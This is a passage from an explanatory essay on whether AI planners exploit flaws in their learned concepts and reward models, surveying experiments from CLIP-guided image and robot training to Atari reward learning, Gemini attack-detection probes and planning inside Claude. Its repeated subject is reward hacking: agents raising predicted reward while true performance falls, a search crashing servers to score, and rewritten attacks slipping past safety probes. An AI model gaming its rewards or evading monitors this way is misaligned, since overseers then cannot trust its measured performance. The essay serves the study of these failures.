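It is also unclear why the method works. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image synthesis, mentions two competing explanations. Adversarial training may make the network learn higher-level features, or it may keep the network's gradients, the directions in which a search adjusts the picture, close to those that lead to realistic pictures. If only the gradients improve, the flaws may remain for a planner that compares whole plans instead of following gradients.

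### The same concept, searched differently

An ordinary network can also give recognizable pictures if the search changes. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists, so the similarity of two lists measures how well a text describes a picture. A search that adjusts individual pixels to raise this similarity produces noise that CLIP scores as an almost perfect match for the text.

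Fort and Whitaker instead built each picture from layers P at different resolutions r, from 1×1 to 224×224, and adjusted all the layers at once:

picture = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ))

The method enlarges all the layers to full size before adding them together, and tanh keeps the pixel values within range. After 100 steps, the search had produced recognizable images of volcanic eruptions and of Cambridge on a winter night.

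The layers change which pictures the search reaches first, but they don't rule out the noise, because the finest layer could produce essentially any picture by itself. Adjusting a coarse layer changes many pixels together, so adjustments that help across a whole region add up, while the pixel-by-pixel adjustments that make up noise mostly cancel out. The search therefore tends to form large shapes before it finds the fine patterns that fool CLIP.

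In addition to using the layers, the researchers scored 32 copies of the picture at each step, each randomly shifted and with added noise, and averaged the results over three CLIP models. Without the layers, these measures gave the picture some structure, but it remained incoherent. The evidence comes mostly from looking at the pictures, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Still, the result complicates the comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, because a concept that looks hopeless under one search can look quite good under another. We can therefore only call a concept robust with respect to a particular way of searching.

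The quality of the concept still matters when the search stays among realistic pictures. A diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing noise, and a classifier can steer it toward a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one as guides, using the same starting noise and target class for both. Guidance from the adversarially trained classifier produced better pictures.

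A planner's search is more like adjusting the coarse layers than adjusting pixels. The laboratory agent chooses among meaningful plans, such as buying a press or hiring a chemist, most of which change many things at once, and it can't set each pixel of its camera image separately. The fact that noise fools an ordinary classifier is therefore weak evidence that a planner would exploit a similar concept.

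But a planner can exploit meaningful options too. Fort and Whitaker's search tended to produce pictures containing the description as text, and they had to penalize pictures for resembling "Optical Character Recognition" to stop it. A picture of the word "volcano" is meaningful, but it doesn't show a volcano. If the laboratory agent's concept had the same weakness, the agent could put a card reading "diamonds" beside its glass beads. An agent with good enough tools could also produce fine patterns in the world, as the laboratory agent does when it designs the film for the beads.

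### Teaching a simulated robot to kneel

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to compute the reward for a simulated humanoid robot. At each moment, the reward was the similarity between a picture of the robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Reinforcement learning adjusted the robot's movements to increase this reward. Training could only produce pictures of poses that the simulator's physics allowed, so it could not raise the reward by adding noise to the pixels.

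The researchers trained the robot to kneel with four CLIP models of different sizes. To compare the models without training a robot each time, they also measured how well each one's scores separated pictures that people had labeled as kneeling from other pictures. They used

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between CLIP's scores and the human labels. D is 0 if they correlate perfectly and about 0.71 if they are unrelated. It fell smoothly as the models grew, but the robot's behaviour changed abruptly. With the three smaller models, it never learned to kneel, and with the largest, it succeeded in 100% of trials. A gradual improvement in a concept can therefore make a sudden difference to what a search achieves with it. This comparison covers only one task, with two training runs per model.

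With the largest CLIP model, the robot learned five of the eight poses the researchers tried, including the splits and the lotus position, and succeeded at those five in every trial. It managed hands on hips in 64% of trials, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the trials, counting each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. For each pose, they trained the robot four times and evaluated the version with the highest CLIP reward. This makes the five successes more convincing, because that version is also the most likely to have exploited CLIP.

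The failures don't show clear exploitation. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that standing on one leg may be impossible for a robot with round feet. The smaller models may have given high scores to poses that weren't kneeling, or they may have scored every pose nearly the same, which would leave the agent nothing to learn from. The success rates alone don't show which of these happened.

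With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt in 36% of trials. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. CLIP had learned mainly from natural images, so these changes helped by bringing the simulator closer to what the concept already covered. The researchers also tried to improve the concept itself by partly removing the parts of CLIP's description of a picture that were unrelated to the difference between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling". This brought CLIP's scores closer to the human labels, especially for the small models.

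Rocamonde and colleagues called the method "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough" (a VLM, or vision-language model, handles both pictures and text), but they left tests under stronger optimization to future work. Later results have been less encouraging. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested such similarity scores in three games. The models gave high scores even when the researchers had changed the instruction or the agent's behaviour so that the two no longer matched. Rewards with these false positives slowed learning and did more harm than giving no reward for following instructions. *MARVL* (2026) found that the scores fluctuated widely even while a robot performed a task perfectly. It also judged the correction that Rocamonde and colleagues had applied to CLIP too inflexible for complex tasks.

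### Does a more accurate concept give better results?

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *RoboReward*. They trained a vision-language model to rate videos of a simulated robot arm from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete), and saved copies of varying accuracy at different stages of training. They then used each copy as the reward model for training robots on three tasks, with the same reinforcement learning method. The more accurate the copy was on videos it hadn't seen, the better the robots did, with a correlation of 0.83.

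This seems to conflict with the classifier that was right only 45% of the time but still held up well under a search. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues started with a robot that had already learned from demonstrations, so its search began among reasonable movements, where ordinary accuracy is a good guide. Santurkar and colleagues' search could adjust every pixel, so it could easily reach pictures unlike any in an accuracy test.

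Larger models have not always been more accurate on robot tasks. Lee and colleagues compared 22 vision-language models on videos of real robots, and none did well on every kind of task. Two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which they had trained on 45,000 scored episodes, came first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models.

A robot's reward should also stay the same when someone rewords the goal. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,390 videos of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of their goals. Three language models checked each rewording, and the researchers dropped it if any of the three models noticed a change in meaning. The table covers the rewordings that turn a description of an action into a description of the result, or the reverse. A contradiction means a model rated the same video as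 a failure (1 or 2) under one wording and a success (4 or 5) under another. The error is the average distance from the correct rating on the five-point scale.

| Model | Parameters | Videos with a contradiction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 25.7% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 19.3% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL | 235 billion | 25.7% | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 20.7% | 1.13 |
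| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 32.1% | 1.12 |
| RoboReward | 4 billion | 8.6% | 0.46 |
| RoboReward | 8 billion | 11.4% | 0.45 |

Larger models were not reliably more consistent, but the two models trained on robot data were much more consistent than the rest. The results for commercial models are slightly more hopeful. Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself on 52.1% of the videos and the newer Gemini 3 Flash on 31.4%, and GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-4o. The study also left out the most capable models of late 2026. A model that gave every video the same rating would never contradict itself, so consistency doesn't guarantee quality. But the contradictions did affect selection. When the researchers had models choose the best of several videos, those with fewer contradictions chose better videos than other models with a similar average error.

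### Probes on a large model

In these tests, a model gives its verdict. Probes that read a model's activations have their own problems with unfamiliar inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes only on fairly short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in whole code repositories.

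The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens (words or pieces of words). It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, because a few harmful sentences hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Another probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, though it was trained on the same short prompts and read the same model. The simple probe's failure therefore doesn't show that Gemini stopped representing the attacks.

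Using the highest score can also increase false alarms on long prompts. One probe that used the single highest-scoring token for each of its components missed none of the long attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless coding requests rose from 1.9% to 44.0% when the researchers surrounded the requests with code. A longer prompt has more tokens, so the highest score is more likely to come from a token that the probe scores too highly. This is an example of the optimizer's curse that involves no planner or attacker.

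Kramár and colleagues also asked three Gemini models to read the prompts and say whether they were attacks. Flash Lite, the smallest, missed 55.4% of the long attacks, Flash missed 6.1%, and Pro, the most capable, missed 13.4%. Pro may have missed more than Flash because it needs more evidence before it calls something an attack, rather than because its concept of an attack is worse. It also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 6.7% of short, harmless questions about security, compared with Flash's 14.1%.

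Long prompts are unfamiliar, but nobody selected them by their scores. The researchers came closer to a search when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as part of a story. The probe with the ten-token windows missed 8.6% of the original short attacks and 42.5% of the rewritten ones. Flash's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 20.7%. A concept can therefore work well when prompt length changes and still fail on deliberately disguised inputs.

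### Better concepts and stronger searches

Scale will plausibly help. Larger CLIP models agreed better with human labels, and larger reward models withstood more optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, more capable models should also learn concepts closer to ours. But results from robotics and Gemini suggest that the improvement is uneven, and that training on the right examples can matter more than size. Fort and Whitaker note that large models still have adversarial examples, and that nobody has found a defence that works at scale.

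One argument against relying on scale is that a more capable model also searches better. Most of these experiments don't test this effect. Rocamonde and colleagues gave the robot a larger CLIP model but kept the same reinforcement learning method. Gao and colleagues optimized language models of two sizes, but an outside optimizer did the search in both cases. In a retargeted model, the concept and the planner would belong to the same network and would probably improve together.

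Suppose a concept gives an undeserved top score to one plan in a million, and the planner's search is as strong as comparing 1,000 random plans. The planner then has about a 0.1% chance of finding a flawed plan. If a larger model's concept is a thousand times better, with one flawed plan in a billion, but its search is as strong as comparing a million plans, the chance is still about 0.1%. By the best-of-n formula, the larger model's search is only about 6.9 nats stronger, and any further increase in search strength would make it more likely than the smaller model to find a flawed plan.

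Language models can already search among meaningful options and find flaws that their developers overlooked. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to look for better ways of disguising attacks. The scoring rule counted a missing response as a success, and in some early runs AlphaEvolve produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers changed the rule, and say that such surprises were common. The flaw was in the scoring rule, not in a model's concept, but AlphaEvolve found it without using pixel-level noise.

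## How does feedback change the outcome?

Kramár and colleagues could correct their scoring rule after AlphaEvolve exploited it. In most other experiments so far, the score stayed fixed during the search. A deployed agent may get more or less corrective feedback than these experiments provided.

New labels correct the agent's concept. In the materials laboratory, a chemist could assay the first coated beads, and the developers could use the result to retrain the agent's concept of a diamond. Observations don't change the concept, but they let the agent replan after each step. If the agent expected heat to turn the beads into diamond and its camera still shows beads, it can drop the plan. Without feedback, the agent carries out the plan it chose at the start.

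Observations can't correct every kind of error, because the agent interprets them with the same concept it used for planning. The agent can discover a wrong forecast by looking at the heated beads. But if the film makes beads activate the diamond concept, the finished beads will seem to the agent to confirm that the plan worked, and only a ground-truth measure can reveal the mistake.

### An agent trained inside its own model of a game

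Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent almost entirely without feedback. The task was a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. The method had five steps:

1. An agent making random moves played the game 10,000 times, and the researchers recorded what it saw and did.
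2. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers.
3. Another network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
4. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a controller that survived as long as possible inside the world model. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, and chose each move from the compressed picture and the world model's memory.
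5. The researchers put the finished controller into the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the world model from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller can reach situations unlike those in the training data, where the world model's predictions are wrong. The controller also had access to the world model's memory, which made it easier to find moves that manipulated the predictions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this kind of agent as optimizing against "the quirks of a neural network".

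A setting called temperature can make such tricks harder. The world model assigns probabilities to possible next pictures, and the simulation uses them to draw one at random. A higher temperature makes the draw more random, so fireballs move less predictably and a trick that needs an exact sequence of events is less likely to work. The table shows how controllers trained at different temperatures performed, with the spread given after ±.

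| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly inside the model and no better than random moves in the real game. At 0.10, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the controller does, so almost any controller would have scored about 2,100. The gap there mostly reflects a broken model rather than a search that found its flaws. Scores for random moves inside the model would help separate these two explanations at the other temperatures, but the researchers don't report them. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than this gap.

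At 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model, presumably because the real fireballs were easier to predict. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less from it.

The scores inside the model would have been a poor guide to the right temperature, since the two highest belong to the two worst controllers. The researchers had to test each controller in the real game to identify 1.15 as the best setting, so some feedback did enter the experiment through them.

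Unlike in the glass beads case, the errors were in the agent's forecasts, and the optimizer, an evolutionary algorithm, was outside the agent. The controller reacted to each picture without comparing plans. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose letting the controller play the real game, retraining the world model on what happens, and repeating the process. They didn't need to do this here, so their results don't show whether it would have stopped the tricks.

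### Replanning and retraining with a real planner

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested both remedies on agents that do plan. Their world model predicts how a scene will look after a series of actions, in the form of numbers from an image encoder. The planner searches for actions that bring the predicted result as close as possible to a picture of the goal. The researchers measured

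gap = actual distance from the goal − predicted distance from the goal

In a simple maze, a planner that used gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance, but the actual distance did not fall with it, so the gap between them grew as the search went on. A planner that sampled many action sequences and concentrated on the best had almost no gap. The gradient planner was exploiting errors in its own world model, so this case is closer to our question than a search by an outside optimizer. The difference between the planners also fits the evidence from images and from MuZero's learned policy that the search method affects which errors it finds.

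In the main tests, the agents carried out only the first part of each plan before observing the result and planning again. This limits the effect of a bad forecast, but each new plan still relies on the same world model. The researchers therefore also ran the gradient planner's plans in a simulator and retrained the world model on what happened. This didn't improve gradient planning, even though the new data came from the very plans whose results the model had mispredicted.

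After adversarial training with small changes to actions and situations, rather than to pixels, gradient planning matched or beat the sampling planner on six simulated tasks. Adversarial training had smoothed the predicted distances that the gradient follows, whereas retraining on corrected plans had hardly changed them.

The gap measures errors in forecasts but can miss errors in the representation of the goal, because the researchers calculated the actual distance by running the final scene through the same image encoder that the planner used. If the encoder couldn't distinguish a wrong result from the goal, the gap would be zero.

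### Updating the reward while the agent learns

New labels made a large difference in Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network called a reward predictor learned to assign rewards that explained these choices:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

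Here R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to earn more predicted reward, while new comparisons of its latest behaviour kept the predictor up to date.

To test this updating, the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. They had a program make the comparisons using the true score to save human effort. Agents trained with the fixed predictor did poorly. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that a predictor trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. The Pong agent may therefore have been pursuing an incomplete goal rather than exploiting errors in a good one.

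In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward predictors from the end of successful training runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. Although these predictors had learned from labels collected throughout training, the new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose predictors were updated as they trained, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score fell, because the agents had found loopholes in the predictor.

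When the researchers kept updating the predictor, a loophole could not last long, because once the agent used it often, it appeared in the clips and received unfavorable labels. In some runs, scores still dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen predictors. A good result with updates therefore doesn't show that the predictor is a robust concept, because new labels may be correcting its errors before the agent can exploit them for long.

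Labels can also introduce errors. To encourage the agent, human labelers tended to prefer clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this sometimes trapped it in repetitive, useless behaviour. For most games, human labels worked about as well as the program's labels, but they were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

### A language model rewarded for its own certainty

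Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, made a similar comparison with a reward that requires no labels. The researchers measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal, and averaged the result over all T tokens of an answer:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

U gives every token the same probability, and pₜ is the model's distribution at position t. The measure is zero when pₜ equals U, and it rises as the model puts more probability on some tokens than others. Reinforcement learning then rewards the answers that score highest on this measure.

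After a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained in this way on 7,500 mathematics problems, its accuracy on a standard test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a model trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy on programming problems rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while that of the model trained on correct answers fell to 8.5%.

The outcome depended on which model calculated the certainty. When a fixed copy of the original model did so, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates, which raised their average certainty. The answers suddenly became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. When the model in training scored its own answers, so that the scorer changed along with it, training stayed stable.

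Unlike in the Atari experiment, the updated scorer here received no new information about which answers were correct. Zhao and colleagues don't establish why it was harder to exploit. Freezing isn't always harmful, though. Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy of Gemma with good results, and Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse by fixing the majority answers in advance. The results probably differ because adding an easy problem raises average certainty but doesn't make a wrong final answer match a fixed one. The risk of exploitation depends on whether the model can raise the score without doing the task better.

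Later studies suggest that updating the scorer only delays the problem. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same training settings with self-certainty and two related rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, eventually below its starting point, but a Qwen model with extra mathematical training kept improving. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better, with little improvement in reasoning. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little.

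He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards based on a model's certainty or on agreement among its answers. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly, and neither collapsed during one pass through the training problems. But nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rahman and colleagues had found that confidence rewards did worse than majority votes, so the ranking may depend on the model and the task. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026) still treats lasting gains from average self-certainty as an open question and proposes using the signal more selectively.

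### How the same concept can look safe or dangerous

Suppose a concept overrates three kinds of plan, and the agent makes 1,000 plans in an experiment. If someone corrects each error as soon as the agent exploits it, the agent exploits errors in at most three plans, or 0.3%. If the concept is never corrected and the agent finds one of the errors early, it may exploit that error in nearly all its plans. The same concept can produce either rate, so neither rate alone is a good measure of the concept's quality.

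Frequent correction can make an agent's concept look better than it is, especially in a toy world, where the errors can run out. In a small maze, a few dozen labels might cover every mistake the agent could exploit. The laboratory agent, by contrast, could respond to each correction by designing a different film. Even if the chemist caught every one, the agent might spend most of its time making fake diamonds. We could learn more about the concept from the number of new errors the agent finds after each correction than from its final success rate.

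Freezing a concept can mislead researchers in the opposite direction. Ha and Schmidhuber's world model learned only from random play, whereas an agent that kept learning would soon have seen that its moves didn't extinguish real fireballs. The result shows that a search can exploit the errors in an outdated model, but it doesn't measure how often an agent with regular corrections would fail. Freezing is still useful for testing how robust a concept is at a given moment. In the Atari study, it revealed flaws that the successful runs had hidden.

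### When correction comes too late or repeats the error

Corrections in these experiments arrived quickly. Christiano and colleagues' labelers usually took three to five seconds to compare two clips. They judged only what they could see in the clips, so they would miss harm that appeared an hour later. If the laboratory makes a batch of beads every day and an assay takes a month, the agent can make 30 batches before the first result arrives. The researchers also asked for labels less often as training went on, with the rate falling by about half when the number of steps doubled, so corrections became rarer as the agent became more skilled.

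Some mistakes also can't be undone. An Atari agent that exploits its reward loses a game and starts another. If the laboratory agent sells its press to pay for coating equipment, a correct label will improve its concept but won't bring back the press. A Sokoban level can become unsolvable, but the experimenter can always reset the board. An experiment that averages over many attempts may treat a mistake as a minor setback when it would be a permanent loss elsewhere.

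More labels don't help if they come from the same flawed concept. If the developers replace the chemist with a second copy of the agent's network, the copy will also classify the beads as diamonds, and retraining will reinforce the error. He, Zuo and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward based on its certainty. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Only three answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

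### What feedback does an agent with tools receive?

A maze agent sees its whole world after every move, and the experimenter has a ground-truth measure. A language-model agent that writes code, searches the web or sends messages gets patchier feedback, though some of it is excellent. He, Zuo and colleagues point out that many answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a computer can check a proposed integral by evaluating it at several points. Compilers and proof checkers are also independent of the model, so they don't become less reliable as it improves.

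These tools can test only what someone has expressed in a form they can check. A compiler can detect that a program is invalid, but not that it solves the wrong problem. A proof checker can confirm a proof of a statement slightly different from the one the user meant. In Wolf and colleagues' study, nearly all of one generator's puzzles ran correctly, but hardly any were useful. For a target such as "what the user intends", the agent may get plenty of feedback about whether each step worked and almost none about whether the result was what the user wanted.

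The user can supply some of what is missing, for instance by telling the agent that glass beads don't count. Such feedback doesn't change the model's weights during ordinary use. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a model can still adapt through the text in its context, and that reward hacking can occur there too. Pan and colleagues' essay experiment is an example of such reward hacking.

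A correction in the context is less permanent than a new label in training, because an agent without a separate memory will start its next conversation with the concept it had before. Even within the conversation, the correction protects a retargeted planner only if it changes the representation the planner maximizes. Otherwise the agent could correctly explain that coated beads aren't diamonds and still choose the plan that produces them.

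## Are large language models enough like the toy agents for results to carry over?

Suppose researchers retarget a maze agent and count how often it exploits its concept under each combination of search strength, concept quality and feedback. Developers who plan to retarget a language model would like to use these counts to forecast how often it will exploit its own concept. Doctors face a similar problem when they use a drug trial in one city to decide how to treat patients in another, and there is a formula for when they can do so.

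### Reweighting a toy result

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who study cause and effect, call a result transportable if it follows from an experiment on one population together with observations of another. In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and New York has a different mix of ages. If no other difference between the cities affects the outcome, doctors in New York can estimate the treatment's effect there without a new trial, by weighting the effect at each age by how common that age is in New York.

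A simple version for exploitation is

R_large = Σ R_toy(s, c, f) × P_large(s, c, f)

R is the share of plans that exploit the concept, s is search strength, c is concept quality and f is feedback. The sum runs over all combinations of s, c and f, and P_large is the share of its plans that the large model makes under each combination. The table gives an invented example in which concept quality is constant.

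| Conditions | Toy agent's rate of exploitation | Share of toy agent's plans | Share of large model's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak search | 1% | 80% | 50% |
| Strong search, quick correction | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Strong search, no correction | 60% | 5% | 20% |

The toy agent exploits its concept in 5.3% of plans overall. Averaging the same rates with the large model's weights gives 15.5%. Using the toy agent's average for the large model would therefore underestimate exploitation by a factor of about three, even though every rate in the table is correct.

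The formula fails if some other difference between the two systems matters. For example, a language model may decline to run searches that would fool it, as Turner expects a reflective agent to do. Its rate would then be lower than the toy agent's under identical conditions, and reweighting would not reveal this.

The comparison also fails if the large model works under conditions that the toy agent never met. Choosing a destination in a 13×13 maze takes at most 5.1 nats of search, so the maze experiment gives no rate for a language model that searches with 12 nats. Extending the curve beyond the data could mislead researchers. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, a curve that still looked fine at one or two nats had fallen almost to zero by 12.

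Even the three factors are hard to compare between toy agents and language models. Gao and colleagues warned against using nats to compare different optimizers, and a maze agent and a language model differ far more than two optimizers of the same model. There is also no common scale for comparing the quality of a maze agent's concept of "cheese" with that of a language model's concept of "what the user intends".

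### The extrapolator's circle

To use the formula, developers must already know that the large model would behave like the toy agent under the same conditions. They could find out by retargeting the large model and counting how often it exploits its concept, but then they wouldn't need the toy agent. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Showing that two systems are alike may require the knowledge that the experiment was meant to provide.

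Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms instead of outcomes, and only at the steps where the systems are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Toxicologists can learn which animal is the better guide to humans without feeding people the poison, by comparing how the three species break it down. At the steps where rats and mice differ, humans are more like rats.

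A planner that exploits a concept proposes plans, predicts their outcomes, scores the outcomes with the concept and selects a plan because of its score. Researchers can look for each of these steps in a language model without retargeting it. Finding all four would show that the model could exploit a concept the way a toy agent does, but not how often it would. If the model never selected plans by an internal score, a toy result about planners that do would hardly apply to it.

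### Shah and Wentworth on retargetable search

Commenters on Wentworth's original proposal debated at length whether trained systems have such a planner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought that the systems we care about probably wouldn't. He argued that search takes more computation than heuristics, rules of thumb that suit particular kinds of problem, and that training strongly favours efficiency. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. Shah allowed that it might compare ten, or even a million, but then the result would depend mostly on which plans the model proposed, and changing how it selects among them might not achieve much.

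Suppose the laboratory agent spent its training making rubies. Its plan generator would mostly suggest ruby furnaces, and a planner retargeted to diamonds could only choose the furnace that yielded the most diamonds. The agent would be nearly useless, but it would also be unlikely to suggest coating glass beads. So if Shah is right, the plan generator's training makes retargeting less powerful and exploitation less likely. His range is also very wide for our purposes, since the heavy-tailed concept works well when a planner compares ten plans and is almost useless when it compares a million.

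Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, explores the most promising routes first, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance. Shah answered that such estimates are specific to a goal, so developers would have to replace them along with the goal. Wentworth thought a general search could produce its own estimates. In a maze, for example, it could ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance between any two squares, a rule that depends on the environment but works for every goal in it.

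Shah and Wentworth turned out to have different designs in mind. Shah pictured a model that is one big search for a single goal, and he expected training to fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth pictured a model that calls a search routine on one subproblem after another, and he wanted to retarget only the outermost call. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail on it. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to what they had trained on, and their search to be more cursory.

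Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult's search, even with full access to edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, and pointed out that people take on new goals all the time. For example, a colleague's job had included dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. This shows that a human planner accepts many goals. But the colleague kept his common sense and scruples while pursuing them, so he is more like the agent Turner hopes for than one that maximizes a concept. Wentworth conceded that a person with a hardwired target would be quite different from a normal human.

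Another participant cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines a general search with heuristics that are only good for judging who is winning. Someone who retargeted it to a goal about its number of pawns would lose the benefit of those heuristics and have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. The program would play badly for the new goal, which is incompetence rather than exploitation. The reply was that systems this specialized won't be generally intelligent, and that general systems are the main danger.

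### Planned rhymes

The exchange rested mostly on intuitions about how trained systems might work. Since then, researchers have found plans inside large language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", units that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how the features affect one another on a given prompt. They then tested their explanation by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

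Researchers gave the language model Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a carrot and ending in "grab it". Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed the middle of the line so that it led naturally to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

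Haiku thus represents at least two candidate words before it starts the line, and the chosen word shapes the ones that lead up to it. This is fairly strong evidence for a plan, and it is much like the evidence from the Sokoban edits.

The researchers did not find anything that ranks the candidate words by estimating how good each finished line would be. Features for the sound of "grab it" activate both words, and presumably Haiku usually writes the more active one. One of the injections even suggests that Haiku doesn't check whether the word it plans to use rhymes. After a line ending in "Claude", the injected word led it to write "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme. This is only a hint, though, because the injection may have been strong enough to override a check.

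Lindsey and colleagues report that they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and that their tracing gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. But Haiku is not the only model that plans this way, since *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning circuits that parallel Haiku's.

### Words a model is ready to say

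In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a more general method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say the word now or later. The calculation starts from

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

where h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t. J measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position or a later one, averaged over 1,000 texts. Combining J with the model's output weights gives a direction for each word. Researchers can then read which words are active at a given point, or swap one for another and leave everything else unchanged.

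In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a swap changed a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light". It also changed Sonnet's next word from "coming" to "morning", before the model reached the end of the line. This confirms the result from Haiku with a different method and a more capable model.

In another experiment, Sonnet had to choose whether to repeat its last action or switch. The prompt listed its earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and included a statement that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. After a happy outcome, representations of words like "repeat" were active and Sonnet chose A again, while after a sad one, representations of words like "switch" were active and it chose B. Swapping these representations reversed the choice in both cases.

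This experiment comes closer to what we need because it edits a strategy rather than a single word. But the prompt had already supplied the evaluation of A, and the researchers replaced the strategy that followed from it. To find an evaluation that ranks plans, they would have to leave the strategies alone, change how good one of them seems to Sonnet, and see whether Sonnet then prefers it.

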